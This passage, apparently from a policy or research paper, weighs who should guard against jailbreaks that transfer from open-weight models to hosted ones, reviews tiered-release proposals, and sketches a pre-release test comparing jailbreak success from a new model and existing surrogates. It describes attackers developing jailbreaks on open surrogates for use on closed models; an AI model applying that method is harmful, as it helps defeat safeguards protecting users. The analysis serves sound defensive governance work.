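On current evidence, hosts should bear the larger duty, since they can act repeatedly and against jailbreaks from every source. Hosts can't fix jailbreaks they don't know about, which is a fair objection to making them solely responsible, but it mainly supports requiring A's releaser to share what it knows. More of the duty would move to the releaser if tests showed that a particular release let attackers do much better than any existing surrogate or template.

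### Releasing in tiers

Several proposals fall between unrestricted release and a ban. They would provide access to a model in stages or vary the conditions of access with the risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers a model through an API and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

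Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. For frontier models above a safety threshold, they suggest limiting downloads to verified researchers, an approach modeled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, or providing protected environments where researchers can work with a model without getting its raw weights.

Tse and colleagues have the newest and most detailed version. Their framework sorts models into three zones:

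- Green models get a full release, with basic safety practices and documentation.
- Yellow models get a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or an API while the developer evaluates the weights for publication.
- Red models stay unreleased until the developer has evaluated them again.

They also base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation.

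These proposals are about open weights in general, and tiers based on capability would handle transfer badly, since small surrogates such as Vicuna would probably face the lightest rules. Transfer also weakens an assumption behind the framework by Tse and colleagues, that a closed model can be allowed a higher risk threshold because its safeguards and restricted access remove some of the danger. These protections remove less of it if attackers can develop jailbreaks on other models first.

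A tier for transfer would have to account for similarity as well as capability. The measure used by Angell and colleagues compares the internal workings of both models, so it isn't practical for A's releaser, who can't see inside B. B's developer could run the comparison once it had A's weights, but a low score wouldn't prove that A was harmless.

A direct test would be more useful. Before publishing A, the releaser would put equal effort into developing jailbreaks on A and on the best existing surrogate, then try both sets on several hosted models with the hosts' permission. If the jailbreaks from A worked clearly better, the releaser would hold back the weights for a few weeks and give those jailbreaks to the hosts. Otherwise, transfer would not be a reason to delay A's release. Tse and colleagues already recommend shared early-warning systems for AI risks, which could be used to alert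 the hosts.

The test would probably miss an effect as small as half a point, which is acceptable if its purpose is to catch unusually good surrogates. It would be cheap for a large company but perhaps not for a university, so hosts or a government institute could run it for small developers. The test would also miss any later training that made A a better surrogate, so hosts would still need to test their models after the release.
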